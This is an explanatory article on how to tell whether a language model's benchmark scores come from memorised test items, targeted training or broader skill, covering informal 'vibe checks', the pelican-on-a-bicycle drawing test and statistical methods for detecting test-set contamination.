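# Separating generalisation, memorisation and training preference in model evaluations

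## What could explain a good test score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, publish their models' scores on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, law and many other subjects. Buyers, regulators and other researchers use these scores to judge which model is better at what. But models can get the same score for different reasons. A model may have a skill that carries over to new tasks, it may have seen the test items during training, or its developer may have trained it heavily on tasks of that kind. The reason greatly affects how well users should expect the model to do on new problems from their own work.

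A language model acquires its abilities in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer trains the resulting "base model" further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of material: example answers to imitate, ratings of the model's replies, and practice problems where a program checks each attempt and training reinforces the successful ones.

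An old rule in machine learning is to keep test items out of training. A model's score on unseen items estimates how it will do on further items of the same sort, whereas its score on familiar items may show only that it can repeat them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls the rule a basic requirement of the field, but says it has become hard to verify at the scale of pretraining. Benchmarks sit on public websites, people discuss the items on forums, and web crawls pick up both. The presence of test items, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data is called contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, considers it likely even when developers act in good faith. It can also be extensive. Qin and colleagues found that one public base model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base,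 wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, along with reference solutions that appeared nowhere in its input.

### One puzzle, three explanations

Suppose a language model correctly solves a small logic puzzle. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Ada says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ada are both knaves. The model answers that Ada is a knight and Ben is a knave. This is right because a knight could not truthfully call himself a knave, so Ben must be a knave. Ada's remark is therefore true, which makes her a knight.

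The model may have seen this exact puzzle in training and stored the solution. Success on a test item is due to memorisation when it depends on the item, or its answer, having been in the training data. If the model saw the puzzle but would have solved it anyway, its success is not due to memorisation.

Alternatively, the developer may have given the model thousands of other knights-and-knaves puzzles to practise on. Training preference means a developer's choice of data and training tasks that favours one domain or task format. (The phrase has nothing to do with training on human preferences, a common post-training method.)

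The model may instead have a skill that extends beyond what it practised. Generalisation means success on tasks that differ from those in training, but the term is vague unless we specify how different the tasks are. For example, the model might succeed only on unseen puzzles with two islanders, or also on puzzles with eight, or even on conflicting clauses in a contract.

These explanations can all be true of the same model, because memorisation and training preference concern where its success came from, while generalisation concerns how far that success extends. For example, heavy training on logic puzzles can give a model a real skill at solving them, so finding that a model had this training is not evidence that it lacks the skill.

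Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found that memorisation and skill increased together on this type of puzzle. They trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on sets of up to 1,000 puzzles, then made small changes to the training puzzles, such as replacing one statement so that the solution changed but the difficulty stayed similar. About half of the eight-islander training puzzles were ones that a model solved in their original form but failed to solve consistently after the change. Yet the same training generally raised accuracy on unseen puzzles, including those with more or fewer islanders than the training puzzles. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) similarly attributes public benchmark scores to a mix of memorised test text, generalisation within the range of the training data, and reliance on surface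 patterns.

Two newer words overlap with these terms. Benchleaking is the entry of a benchmark's own test items into training, which makes memorisation possible. Benchmaxxing is optimising towards a benchmark without its test items. Qin and colleagues give as examples synthesising similar items, tuning a model to the answer format and guessing what a grader rewards. Benchmaxxing is thus a narrow form of training preference, aimed at one benchmark. Developers have a motive for it, since leaderboard positions help to sell models. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theoretic paper, proves that current benchmarks place developers in a contest with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies they choose, at least one could gain by changing its own strategy alone. But training preference doesn't require this motive, since a company that wants to sell a good coding assistant will train on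 a lot of code whether or not anyone publishes a coding benchmark.

### What each explanation predicts

Separating the explanations requires testing the model on more than the original items. An altered item is a known test item changed so that a remembered answer is wrong. For example, the island puzzle can be altered so that Ben says exactly one of the two is a knave. If Ada were a knight, Ben would be a knave telling the truth, which is impossible. Ada is therefore now the knave and Ben the knight, and a model that repeats the stored solution gets both islanders wrong. A fresh item is one that was written after the developer collected the training data, or that was never published. The comparison furthest from the original items uses tasks of similar difficulty in a domain that no developer singled out for training.

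| Main source or reach of success | Original items | Altered items | Fresh items of the same kind | Comparable tasks in an untargeted domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | High | Low, often with the old answer repeated | Low | Low |
| Training preference, with skill confined to the targeted domain | High | High if the practice was varied, lower if it was narrow | High if the items resemble the practice tasks | Low |
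| Generalisation beyond the targeted domain | High | High | High | High |

Scores on the original items can't distinguish between the explanations, because every explanation in the table predicts success on them. Altered and fresh items mainly expose memorisation. Only the last column shows whether a skill extends beyond the targeted domain.

Controlled evidence supports the first row. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with a setting for how strongly a model memorises a few test items that recur in its training data. As the setting increased, GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, answered more of those items correctly, while its accuracy on unseen items stayed flat. Accuracy on unseen items was similarly stable in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark tested.

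The second row is less certain. Qin and colleagues expect high scores from benchmaxxing to disappear on altered and freshly written items too, which would make benchmaxxing look just like memorisation. Whether this happens seems to depend largely on how varied the training was. Training on thousands of different island puzzles probably prepares a model for new ones, while gains from tuning to the quirks of a single test may not survive a small change in the instructions. A drop on altered items is therefore a sign of either memorisation or very narrow training, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

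### Putting numbers on the gaps

In an invented example, a model scores 82% on the original items of a logic benchmark, 70% on fresh items of the same kind, and 55% on comparable tasks in an untargeted domain. A natural way to interpret these scores is to subtract each from the one before, which assumes that the three sets of tasks are equally difficult and that the effects of memorisation and training preference simply add up. On those assumptions, the fall from 82% to 70% suggests that memorisation contributed 12 points, and the fall from 70% to 55% suggests that training preference contributed 15. The remaining 55 points would reflect ability that does not depend on either.

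Difficulty is hard to match even within one kind of task. If the fresh puzzles are slightly harder, so that a model with no exposure to either set would score 4 points lower on them, then memorisation accounts for only 8 points of the 12-point gap. Testing people, or models too old to have seen either set, can show whether the difficulty differs. The problem is worse across domains, because there is no common scale for comparing the difficulty of a logic puzzle and a contract clause. A score of 55% on contract questions may reflect missing knowledge of contracts or an unfamiliar answer format, and have little to do with what the developer focused on in training.

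Additivity fails for a more interesting reason, which is that memory and skill overlap. Imagine that the model remembers the answers to 40% of the original items and gets all of those right, and that it solves 70% of the rest by skill. Its score is then

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82,

the 82% of the example. So the 12-point gap is compatible with a model that has memorised two-fifths of the test. Memory added only 12 points because the model could have solved most of the remembered items anyway.

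The size of each factor's contribution also depends on which factor is removed first. Removing memorisation lowers the score by 12 points, to 70%. If the model's skill at the logic items would be 55% without targeted training, removing that training next lowers the score by another 15 points. In the reverse order, removing targeted training first gives a score of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55, or 73%, which is a drop of only 9 points, and removing memorisation next lowers it by 18. The total drop is 27 points in both cases, and neither way of dividing it between memorisation and training preference is the correct one.

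That arithmetic still treats memory and skill as separate, but the same training can produce both. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the same puzzles supplied both the memorised answers and the improvement on unseen puzzles, so removing them from training would also have lowered the score on fresh items. *Memory Dial* found no such link. The most likely reason for the difference is the training material. A thousand puzzles with one underlying logic give a model something to learn besides the answers, whereas a few repeated items in a general body of text may not. Targeted training can also raise scores in domains it did not target. In that case, the 55% is too high to serve as a baseline, and the 15 points understate the effect of the training.

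### Can skill be bought?

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) described this problem in general terms before chatbots were widely used. Chollet notes that a person who plays chess well must have learned it through some general ability to learn, so we can expect that person to pick up other skills too. This inference fails for machines because their builders can supply the skill, either by writing it in by hand or by providing enough training data. IBM's engineers largely wrote it in by hand for Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had no use outside similar board games. Chollet calls the knowledge a system starts with "priors" and what it learns from "experience", and argues that unlimited amounts of either can produce any level of skill at a task known in advance.

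Chollet's limiting case is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. When the program meets a new situation, it finds the nearest stored one and plays that move. With enough entries it plays very well, but adding entries doesn't improve its ability to handle novelty, because the rule for what counts as "nearest" fixed that ability from the start. OpenAI Five came close to this case. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players well below that level had found reliable ways to beat it.

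A test can be new to a model without being new to its developer. Chollet calls success in situations the system has not encountered "system-centric" generalisation, and success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered "developer-aware" generalisation. A fresh island puzzle is new to a model that practised on ten thousand others, but hardly new to the developer, who knew that such puzzles were coming and arranged the practice. An ordinary held-out test guarantees only that the items are new to the system, so it can detect memorisation but miss training preference. Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. "Local" generalisation covers new cases of a familiar task, "broad" generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks without further human help, and "extreme" generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features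 with earlier ones.

Chollet's argument shows that a system can score highly and still generalise weakly, but it does not show that any particular high-scoring system does. Chollet also grants that skill at chess is the right thing to measure if all one wants is a chess machine. In 2019, Chollet thought deep learning systems were much like the lookup table, but the evidence on that has since changed.

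Much of it comes from Chollet's own benchmark series, ARC-AGI. The early versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule to infer from a few examples, and the official score is based on a private set of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, now credits reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with some ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. But in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) it also argues that a private test set no longer rules out preparation. A developer can have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process until the practice set covers the full range of puzzles from which the private ones are drawn. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two versions. Its evidence is that Google's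 Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that the organisers cannot tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional. The colour code is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raised the score.

The third version replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions or a stated goal. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1% on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Such results make it hard to maintain that these systems merely look up the nearest stored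 case. But Chollet's question about priors and experience still applies to the new score, since practice on similar games could account for part of the rise.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

So far the discussion has assumed that a logic benchmark measures logic. Psychologists have long called the property of measuring what a test is meant to measure construct validity. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They distinguish the phenomenon from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

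A review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, conducted with 29 expert reviewers, found that about 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. GSM8K shows how construct validity depends on what the scores are used to claim. According to the review, the benchmark is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably inflated scores over time. Anyone who reads the scores as a measure of general logical reasoning needs to give a further argument.

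Contamination damages construct validity, because repeating a stored answer is not reasoning, but validity can also fail when the data is clean. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success there would not predict success with larger numbers. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by shash42, describes a subtler fault in multiple-choice tests. Test writers often add the wrong options artificially, and a model can sometimes pick out the correct one as the odd one out without seeing the question. Such a model has neither memorised the item nor acquired the skill. Fresh items would not expose it if the same people wrote them in the same way, because those items would have the same flaw.

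Construct validity also matters for the last column of the table, since choosing a task from an untargeted domain requires some idea of which tasks draw on the same ability. Benchmark names are a poor guide to this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, which one wouldn't expect if "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities that the benchmarks measured well. In some cases, benchmarks that shared an answer format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a label. The accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Either one broad ability behind many tests or developers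 training hard for everything at once would produce this pattern, and the correlations alone can't distinguish between the two.

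## Why can a few informal trials not tell the explanations apart?

Most users of language models never build a set of altered or fresh items. They rely on a vibe check, an informal judgement based on a few prompts that they choose and assess themselves. People often then explain what they saw, saying for example that a model "really understands" code or that its developer "just trained on the test". A handful of prompts can rarely support either conclusion.

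### How people run vibe checks

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical people who use AI tools every day. In the survey, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. About three-quarters typically try tasks from their own work, and 65% compare the outputs of different models. About half (51%) improvise their prompts, while 10% have a consistent set and 18% have a "golden prompt" that they always use. When they judge the answers, 92% care about correctness, 59% about clarity and 41% about fit with their own way of working.

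Among those who answered the question, 86% had used a model that felt significantly better or worse than its published scores suggested. This does not show that contamination is widespread, because the question covered surprises in both directions, and 61% of respondents thought that benchmarks fail to measure fit with their work. A model can feel worse than its scores because it memorised the test, because its developer trained it on similar tasks, or because its answers are long-winded.

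Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube reviews, 10 Reddit threads and 10 blog posts or news articles. They chose these for variety, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common any habit is. In these comparisons, testers adapt both the prompt and their standard for judging the answer at once. For instance, they add details of their own project to the prompt or leave the request vague on purpose.

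To test how much this matters, researchers took short Python tasks from two benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them for four invented users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer. One task is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner asks for simple code with an explanation before each block, while the advanced developer asks for only the final code and a very brief note. Pairs of models then answered the prompts, and other language models judged the answers. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges applied the invented user's criteria.

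On the original prompts of one benchmark, changing only the judging criteria reversed the result between GPT-5.1 and the weaker GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons by the beginner's criteria and 91% by the advanced developer's. Rewriting the prompts for the beginner raised its win rate from 3% to 77%, whereas a neutral rewording raised it only to 6%. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-5.1 tends to answer concisely unless asked otherwise, while GPT-OSS-20B tends to write like a tutor. By contrast, Qwen3-32B won 54% of its comparisons with the smaller Qwen3-14B by the beginner's criteria, whichever prompts were used.

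The effect of the rewritten prompts is less certain than these figures suggest. When human annotators checked a few of those comparisons, they agreed with one another on only about 28% of judgements, counting ties. Agreement was much higher on the original prompts, where people and model judges picked the same winner 89% of the time, although the researchers had selected cases that were easier to judge. Even so, neither model's training changed between the 3% and 91% results, so anyone using training to explain a vibe check first has to rule out the tester's own preferences.

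### Success that every explanation predicts

Suppose that a tester has no such preferences and uses prompts with clear right answers. There is still a problem of logic. A result favours one explanation over another only if the two predict it with different probabilities. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(result if A) / P(result if B).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the result barely changes the odds, however impressive the answer looked.

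In an invented example, a model solves a well-known coding puzzle, and the main reason is memorisation, training preference or broad generalisation. (In reality, all three can contribute.) A model that has memorised the solution might succeed 95% of the time, one trained on many such puzzles 90%, and one with broad programming skill 85%. Someone who starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely should, after seeing the model succeed, move from 33% each to about 35%, 33% and 31%.

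More successes of the same sort help less than one might expect. If a model solves ten different well-known puzzles, the odds of memorisation against broad skill are (0.95/0.85)¹⁰, or about 3 to 1. But this figure depends entirely on the guess that the chance of success is 95% under memorisation and 85% under broad skill. If both are 90%, the ten successes don't favour either explanation, and nobody knows these chances to within five percentage points. Running the same prompt again, as 39% of the survey's respondents do, is even less useful for separating the explanations. It shows whether the model is consistent, and a stored answer is likely to be consistent too.

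An altered puzzle is far more informative. If memorisation gives only a 10% chance of success on it, against 80% for targeted practice and 85% for broad skill, a single success cuts the probability of memorisation from 33% to 6%. Targeted practice and broad skill remain almost equally likely, at 46% and 49%. One well-chosen prompt can therefore provide more evidence than a hundred familiar ones. Vibe checks are weak partly because they are small, but also because people seldom choose prompts that separate the explanations.

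Failures on famous prompts can also be informative, because a model that fails a well-known puzzle has probably not memorised it. On the figures above, a failure is three times as likely under broad skill (15%) as under memorisation (5%), so one failure shifts the odds towards broad skill about as much as ten successes shift them towards memorisation.

### Ten prompts

A few trials also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model gets eight out of ten prompts right, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the underlying success rate, runs from about 49% to 94%. The invented model in the previous section scored 82% on original items, 70% on fresh ones and 55% in an untargeted domain, and all three figures lie inside that range. A tester would need nearly 200 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 82% and 70% at the usual 5% significance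 level.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the more familiar formula for error bars, which relies on the central limit theorem, is unreliable for samples this small. For eight out of ten, it gives a range of 55% to 105%. For ten out of ten, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval extends down to 72%. In their simulations with a single model, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian alternative remained reliable on small samples, and the paper recommends either.

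Even the Wilson interval is too narrow for most vibe checks, because it assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the tasks of interest. A model's results on ten bugs from one codebase tend to be correlated. People also choose prompts about what interests them, which is often what interests everyone else. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined prompts from an arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming, and many users had submitted the same question, which was already known in the community as a test of models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes similar clustering in 33,000 samples from Chatbot Arena, which included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

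Developers can prepare for prompts like these without knowing what any particular user will ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much such preparation helps by training versions of one model that differed only in how much arena data the training mix contained. It then compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 separate prompts of the same general kind. The version without arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version with the most won 49.9%. A user who tries a few typical questions may therefore be testing the model on the kind of prompt it was trained on. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they often vibe-test in coding, a domain that developers have good reason to concentrate on. Their prompts may be new to the model, but they reveal little about how far its skill extends beyond such domains.

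### Standards that move

A likelihood ratio also requires a fixed definition of success, but in informal testing the definition often changes along the way. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study in which nine people used a tool to help grade a language model's outputs. One task was to extract the names of things from tweets, and two participants began with the rule that every extracted item had to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Other participants added criteria when they met a kind of mistake they hadn't anticipated. The paper calls this "criteria drift".

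*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same tendency among domain experts and lay users. It raises the question of whether people were discovering what they had wanted or merely reacting to the outputs. Either may be useful to someone designing a product, but both are a problem for someone asking why a model succeeded. If the tester settles on a standard only after reading the answer, the probability of "success" under each explanation depends on the tester's reaction, and there is no good way to estimate it.

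People's standards also drift over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of about 17%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, which was used to approximate the same voter. Obvious explanations, such as harder prompts and changes to the site, did not account for the rise.

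In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People became harder to please but still preferred the same models. This is a good reason to trust side-by-side comparisons more than memories of how good a model seemed earlier. But a comparison can also create a preference between outputs that barely differ. According to *Who Defines "Best"?*, users picked a winner in 79% of such cases.

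### The pelican on the bicycle

The best-known golden prompt is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. An SVG is a picture written as code that describes its lines and shapes, so a language model can write one without any special image-generating ability. Willison began posting the results in October 2024, as a joke about how hard it is to compare models. For about a year, better models tended to draw better pelicans. The prompt also became famous, and readers kept asking whether AI companies were training for it.

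Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that the labs would get caught. If a model ever produced an excellent pelican, he would try other creatures on other means of transport, and much worse results there would reveal the training. In the terms used above, he proposed to look for a result with a large likelihood ratio. He also pointed out that even the best models still drew pelicans on bicycles badly, so any training for the prompt was clearly not going well. This was a sensible use of failure as evidence, but it could work only while models still drew the pelicans badly.

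In April 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough to run on a laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, Willison (2026) admits to "a little glint of suspicion". He tried the check by using up a secret prompt he had saved for it, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly for a comment in its code that read "Sunglasses on flamingo!"

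The second win is weak evidence against training on the pelican alone, because it comes from one drawing per model and the judge knew which model had drawn what. The judge had presumably not planned to consider amusing comments in the code. A flamingo on a unicycle is also similar enough to a pelican on a bicycle that practice drawing one might well help with the other.

### Castillo's grid

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran the same check systematically. The experiment paired each of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). The wording of the 48 prompts was almost identical to Willison's, and the famous prompt was one of them. Seven models from seven companies each drew every combination three times, making 1,008 drawings. Another model, GPT-5.6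 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

If a company had trained its model for the prompt, the model should draw pelicans, bicycles, or pelicans on bicycles better than its other drawings would suggest. In the simple rankings, pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low ranks don't rule out training, because a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard, and a model could have practised bicycles a great deal and still draw them worse.

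Castillo therefore fitted a regression that accounts for difficulty by estimating how good each company's drawings are in general and how hard each combination is for everyone. It then tests whether a company's drawings of pelicans, of bicycles, or of the exact combination score higher than those two estimates predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average company scores 4.0 over the whole grid and 3.5 on the pelican on a bicycle. A company that scores 4.2 over the grid should then score about 3.7 on the pelican on a bicycle. If it scored 4.5, it would have an unexplained boost of 0.8.

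| Possible boost, compared with the average company | Range across the seven companies | Closest to a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pelicans, on any vehicle | −0.11 to +0.14 | None (smallest p = 0.25) |
| Bicycles, with any animal | −0.18 to +0.27 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, +0.27 (p = 0.022) |
| The exact combination | Largest is +0.35 | GLM-5.2, +0.35 (p = 0.12) |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real effect. Of the 21 estimates, only Gemini's for bicycles has a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and about one such result would be expected by chance in 21 tests. Its p-value is also well above the stricter threshold of about 0.002, which corrects for the number of tests.

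Castillo also checked for a memorised scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other combination. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because 81% of all animals on bicycles and 78% of all pelicans faced right, and two other combinations reached 20 out of 21. Recurring props were no stronger evidence, since every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, and nobody suspects that this combination is a benchmark.

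Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, welcomed the work and described his own earlier checks as random spot checks. But the null result is modest. The confidence intervals average about ±0.6 points on a five-point scale, so the test would miss any smaller boost, and only three drawings per company directly test the famous combination. GLM-5.2 is the case to re-examine, because Willison had separately remarked that its pelicans were better than those of models he considered stronger. If its true boost is 0.35, roughly ten drawings of each combination, instead of three, would probably have detected it.

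Another weakness, which Castillo acknowledges, is the use of a single AI judge. Nobody checked whether it would give the same drawing the same rating twice. It also comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. A bias towards one company's style should do little harm, because it would raise that company's scores across the whole grid and the regression compares each company's cells with one another. It would be more serious if the judge couldn't tell a good pelican from a mediocre one, because that would produce a null result whether or not anyone had trained for the prompt.

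The regression also can't detect a boost that all seven companies share equally. It measures each company against the average company, so it would count any gain from equal training on the pelican as part of the combination's estimated difficulty. Only the simple rankings could show such a boost. A rank of 42nd out of 48 makes a large one unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one.

### What the grid could not catch

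Willison's argument that cheats would get caught works only against a narrow kind of cheating. The invented company scores 4.2 over the grid and 3.7 on the famous prompt. If it now trains its model on many drawings in code, of all sorts of subjects, and every cell rises by 0.4, the grid average becomes 4.6 and the pelican on a bicycle scores 4.1. The regression predicts that same 4.1 for a company with that average, so the unexplained boost is zero. Castillo calls this kind of training "SVGmaxxing" and says the experiment can't detect it, because such a company looks identical to one whose model is simply good.

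This possibility is real. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it advertised improved SVG animation. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes a video that Google's Jeff Dean posted at the time, showing a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates. Willison had planned to use much the same area to catch cheating, and he praised Google for showing what the model could do.

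A model that can draw any animal on any vehicle has a real skill, useful to anyone who needs such drawings, so it would be odd to call this cheating. But the training can undermine the inference from good pelicans to a good model. By July 2026, Willison considered the connection between the two "mostly severed" and thought that Gemini might have been optimised for animals on vehicles in general (*Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, 2026). Testing more animals won't show whether targeted training explains a high score. That requires comparing the model's drawings with its work in domains that nobody targeted.

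The pelican drawings have since improved a good deal. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) judged in September that GPT-6 Astra drew a better pelican at its lowest reasoning setting than any GPT-5.6 Sol model did at any setting. His earlier argument, which relied on the drawings being bad, is therefore much weaker. We would expect better pelicans from training on the prompt, training on drawing code or a general gain in ability, and Castillo's experiment was too early to include GPT-6 Astra.

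### What vibe checks are good for

Vibe checks are still useful. Most people who try out a model want to know whether it will help them, and the reason for its success may not matter much if their future tasks resemble the ones they tried. A developer who cares about short answers and code that fits an existing project can learn more from an afternoon of use than from a table of scores. The reversals that Itzhak and colleagues found between a beginner's and an expert's criteria are noise to someone studying training data, but a beginner choosing a model needs to know about them. People can also test a model on private work, such as a task from a codebase that was never published, where it is unlikely to have memorised the solution.

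Users can make an informal trial much more reliable by collecting a few dozen recent tasks before looking at any answers, writing down what a good answer must contain, and comparing the models with their names hidden. This gives a fairer estimate of how well each model does the user's own work, but it still won't show whether success came from targeted training or from a broader ability.

Informal use can also turn up things that nobody thought to measure. In his post on Kimi K3, Willison noticed from one pelican drawing that the model used 13,241 tokens (fragments of text) on reasoning before it drew anything, and that the drawing cost 25 cents. The token count for a one-word prompt suggested that a hidden instruction of about 85 tokens came before the user's prompt. More recently, Willison (2026) says in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* that he gets the most interesting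 insights from comparing models of the same family, or one model at different reasoning settings. Those comparisons hold more of the training constant than comparisons between different companies' models do.

A surprising answer is also a good starting point for a proper investigation if the tester turns the suspicion into a prediction that could fail. For example, if the developers trained the model on the pelican, the pelican should look better than the heron, after allowing for difficulty. Castillo's test of that prediction cost about $80.

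## How can one show that a model has seen the test items?

Castillo looked for training on the pelican prompt indirectly, through the quality of the drawings. There are more direct ways to check whether particular test items were in the training data, and the choice between them depends mostly on access. People who have the training data can search it, and those who can obtain the probabilities a model assigns to text can check whether the test is suspiciously likely. Everyone else has to work from the model's outputs, for example by trying to get it to write out test items that aren't in the prompt.

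All these methods detect contamination. They can't show that a model succeeded because of it, which takes a different kind of experiment.

### Searching for shared text

Investigators who have the training data usually search it for long sequences of words that also occur in the test. Few developers publish their data, so *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* instead searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A question was flagged if the top five results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. For a 20-word question, that means at least four of its 13 overlapping sequences. This rule flagged 13.8% of the questions. The rates for single subjects are much less reliable, because each subject had only nine questions. Philosophy had the highest rate, with six of its nine questions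 flagged (95% Wilson interval: 35% to 88%).

A web page is not necessarily in a model's training data, and even a match in the training data does not always mean that the model has seen the test items. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test that takes its passages from Wikipedia. A search will find those passages in almost any large training set, whether or not the questions and answers are there too. Word searches also miss reworded or translated items, which only a comparison of meaning can find. Outsiders normally have to trust the developer's own search, which can fail, as OpenAI's did because of a bug when it prepared GPT-3.

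### Suspiciously likely text

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and training raises the probabilities of the training text. One can therefore add up the log probabilities over a test item and check whether the total is unusually high. It is hard to know what total to expect from a model that never saw the item, because such a model can also find the text likely. Island puzzles all open with much the same sentences about knights and knaves, so a model that has read a few will find the next one easy to predict. A capable model may also give a correct solution a high probability because it can solve the problem.

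Oren and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a benchmark's published order with random reorderings of the same items. A benchmark is usually published as a file, and the order of its items is often arbitrary. Skill at logic can help a model predict the text of an island puzzle, but it can't help the model predict that the puzzle about Ada and Ben comes just before one about Cleo and Dan. If the model assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order than to the reorderings, it has almost certainly trained on the file.

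In the basic version of the test, one shuffles the items many times, obtains the model's probability for each version of the file, and calculates

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

If there are 99 shuffles and none is more probable than the published order, p is 1/100. For a model that never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it will come first only 1% of the time. Investigators who report contamination only when p is 0.01 or lower will therefore be wrong in at most 1% of tests on clean models. This limit holds however capable the model is, so a low p is much stronger evidence of contamination than a high probability alone.

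The basic version needs a lot of computation, because p can't fall below 0.01 with 99 shuffles, or below one in a million with fewer than about a million. The researchers therefore prefer to split the file into blocks of neighbouring items, typically 50 blocks, and to shuffle within each block. For each block they compute

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders.

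If the model has not seen the test items, s should average zero across the blocks, and a t-test checks whether the average is higher. The t-test's guarantee is only approximate because it relies on having enough data, but very small p-values no longer require too much computation.

To find out how much exposure the test can detect, Oren and colleagues mixed ten test sets into 20 billion tokens of text and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the result. The seven sets that appeared ten or more times all gave p-values below one in ten billion. The three that appeared once gave 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test can miss a set that the model has trained on in full. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies.

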